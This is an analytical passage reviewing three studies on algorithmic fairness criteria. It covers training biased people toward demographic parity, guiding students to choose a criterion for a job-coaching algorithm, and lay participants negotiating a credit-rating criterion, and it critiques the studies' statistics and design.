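Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, tried to change people's habits so that they could later decide fairly without an algorithm. Participants came from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Most played landlords and judged which Americans had a high income, while the rest played loan officers and judged who was a high credit risk. The researchers told them to be accurate and to satisfy demographic parity by choosing the same share of white and non-white people, or of men and women.

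After 459 people had each judged 100 profiles, the researchers continued with 99 who had favoured white people or men by at least about 3 percentage points. Fifty of them received only feedback on their own rates, for example that they had judged 25.4% of white people and 12.2% of others to have a high income.

The other 49 received the same feedback plus guidance. A statistical model estimated which facts each person relied on, and another model, trained on the same answers but with a fairness constraint, showed how that person could decide more equally. These participants saw the two sets of criteria side by side, along with five judgements they should have made differently. They went through five rounds of guidance and practice before judging another 100 profiles.

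Many people in both the guidance and feedback groups made more equal choices, and the improvement did not differ significantly between the groups. Guidance changed more of the facts people considered important and made them less confident that they had been fair. In their comments, 19 of the 49 people with guidance mentioned a specific bias in their own criteria, such as relying too much on education, compared with 3 of the 50 with feedback. Many people in the feedback group simply adjusted how many they chose from each race or sex.

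It is uncertain how much either method helped, because every participant received one of them and the researchers had selected people for their gap on the first test. Suppose 37 of 100 profiles show white people, and someone gives each profile a 20% chance of being chosen, whatever the race. About a third of the time, their choices will favour white people by 3 points or more purely by chance. Some of the selected participants would probably have shown a smaller gap on a second test without any help.

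People resisted the two methods differently. In the feedback group, 14 of the 50 people objected to demographic parity itself or to adjusting numbers to meet it. One wrote that "the percentage should not be adjusted based on race". Yang and colleagues found no such backlash in the guidance group, but 11 of its 49 members rejected the guidance, most often because they disagreed with its criteria after examining them. Another 21 examined the criteria and accepted them. Four wanted to follow the guidance but couldn't work out how.

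Some of the objections to demographic parity may have rested on a factual mistake. Yang and colleagues had chosen the profiles so that the same share of each group had a high income or posed a high risk. Anyone who judged every profile correctly would have met demographic parity without adjusting any numbers. The instructions left this out, so participants may have assumed that the groups differed. Telling them would help distinguish those who were wrong about the sample from those who reject demographic parity on principle.

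The improvement is mostly evidence that participants followed instructions, since in the final test they were still told to equalise the rates and could earn a bonus for accuracy and fairness. A later test without the instructions or the bonus would show whether any of them had come to value equal rates. Some participants also overcorrected and favoured non-white people or women.

Yang and colleagues think that the criterion should be taken from a consensus in society, and they advise against guiding people towards one where no consensus exists, as in deciding who gets an organ transplant. The criterion must also suit the system people work in. For example, training the bank's reviewer in demographic parity would reinforce the overrides that violate equalised odds, the designer's chosen criterion.

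### Guiding people to a criterion

A designer can help people choose a criterion instead of training them to meet one. This takes far fewer questions than learning a criterion from their judgements of individual cases. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, tested this approach on 109 science and engineering students in Zurich.

The students read about an employment agency whose algorithm decides which job seekers get coaching. Coaching costs $10,000 per person, which the agency loses if the person doesn't find a job. The students could evaluate the same set of decisions by four criteria.

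| What should be equal for both races | White job seekers | Black job seekers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct predictions | 77% | 72% | 5 points |
| Share who get coaching (demographic parity) | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| Share who get coaching, among those it would help (equal opportunity) | 78% | 69% | 9 points |
| Share of everyone who gets coaching and finds a job | 69% | 46% | 23 points |

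These published figures contain a mistake. If 88% of white job seekers get coaching and 69% get it and find a job, then 19% get it without finding one. But if that 69% is 78% of the white job seekers whom coaching would help, then coaching wouldn't help only about 12% of white job seekers, which is less than the 19%. Either the demographic parity or the equal opportunity figures must be wrong, though correcting either pair leaves the gaps in the same order.

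The 54 students in the comparison group chose a criterion directly. The other 55 answered two questions that together determined their criterion. They first decided who benefits from the decisions: everyone who gets coaching, only those who then find a job, or everyone the algorithm is right about. They then decided whether to compare the benefits among all job seekers or only among those coaching would help, on the grounds that money spent on the others is wasted.

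Three of the six possible combinations of answers lead to equal opportunity, and each of the other criteria results from one combination. The counts below follow from the figures that Kandul and colleagues report.

| Criterion | Chosen directly | Chosen with guidance | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 of 54 (35%) | 6 of 55 (11%) | 17% |
| Demographic parity | 14 (26%) | 8 (15%) | 17% |
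| Equal opportunity | 17 (31%) | 31 (56%) | 50% |
| Equal share coached and employed | 4 (7%) | 10 (18%) | 17% |

Guidance clearly shifted the choices. Kandul and colleagues emphasise the rise in the last criterion, which they consider the best match for a comparison of benefits. They report the rise as highly significant (z = 3.28), but the counts, 4 of 54 and 10 of 55, give a z of only about 1.7, below the usual threshold for significance. The larger shifts were away from equal accuracy and towards equal opportunity.

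These changes don't show that guidance helped people find the criterion that fits their values, because the guided choices did not differ significantly from random answers to the two questions. The students may have held different firm views that happened to produce this pattern, or they may have had no strong view and ended up with equal opportunity because half of the routes through the questions led there. Asking the same students again, with the questions arranged differently, would help show which. The guidance probably did not correct a misunderstanding of the errors, since both groups had to answer questions about false positives and false negatives before they chose.

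Guidance also made no significant difference to how fair the students found the agency's decisions. After choosing a criterion, they calculated the gap between the races and rated the decisions again. Everyone rated the same decisions, but ratings were about 0.6 points lower for each additional 10 points in the gap. People who had chosen equal accuracy, where the gap was 5 points, gave an average rating of 4.2, compared with 2.5 among those whose criterion had a gap of 23 points.

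The students who chose equal accuracy may already have been less troubled by the decisions. But if the gap itself drives the ratings, an agency could make its decisions seem fairer by steering people towards the criterion with the smallest gap. Kandul and colleagues warn that such guidance can manipulate people, and suggest that regulators may need to intervene when it is biased or misleading.

### Negotiating a criterion

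People who prefer different criteria can try to negotiate a shared one. In *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024), 18 people without a background in AI explored eight criteria for a credit-rating model and ranked their favourites, and 17 of them then negotiated in three teams.

No participant ranked demographic parity first. Seven chose conditional statistical parity, more than chose any other criterion. It requires equal rates of good ratings across groups among people who are alike in relevant ways, such as employment, savings and credit history. Participants liked that it compares people with similar qualifications. One objected that age affects credit history and employment, so comparing only people who match on these can hide a disadvantage linked to age.

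One team decided mostly by majority vote, and another held a debate that two members dominated. In the third, everybody explained their choices but nobody changed their mind, and voting failed because the members accepted only unanimous decisions. All three teams eventually combined conditional statistical parity with a criterion for individuals, usually counterfactual fairness. One member proposed checking the groups first and using the individual test if somebody complained.

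These compromises brought the criterion closer to people's views without requiring them to share values. A reviewer might accept such a criterion because she had a say in it, even if it wasn't her first choice. But the study included no lenders or reviewers, and its participants took the role of people the model rates. Views may also keep changing after an agreement. In the later study of lay auditors, Luo and colleagues found that people sometimes revised their priorities as they examined the algorithm more closely.

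Small samples make these compromises even harder to check than the auditors' strict limits. All three teams wanted conditional statistical parity to hold for subgroups such as young women. Suppose a bank divides 1,000 applicants by sex, three age bands, foreign worker status, four types of job and three levels of savings. That makes 144 cells with about seven people in each. If the bank approves 70% of applicants regardless of sex, age or foreign worker status, the approval rates in two cells will still differ by about 20 points on average, which is more than the participants' average limit of 13 points for subgroups.
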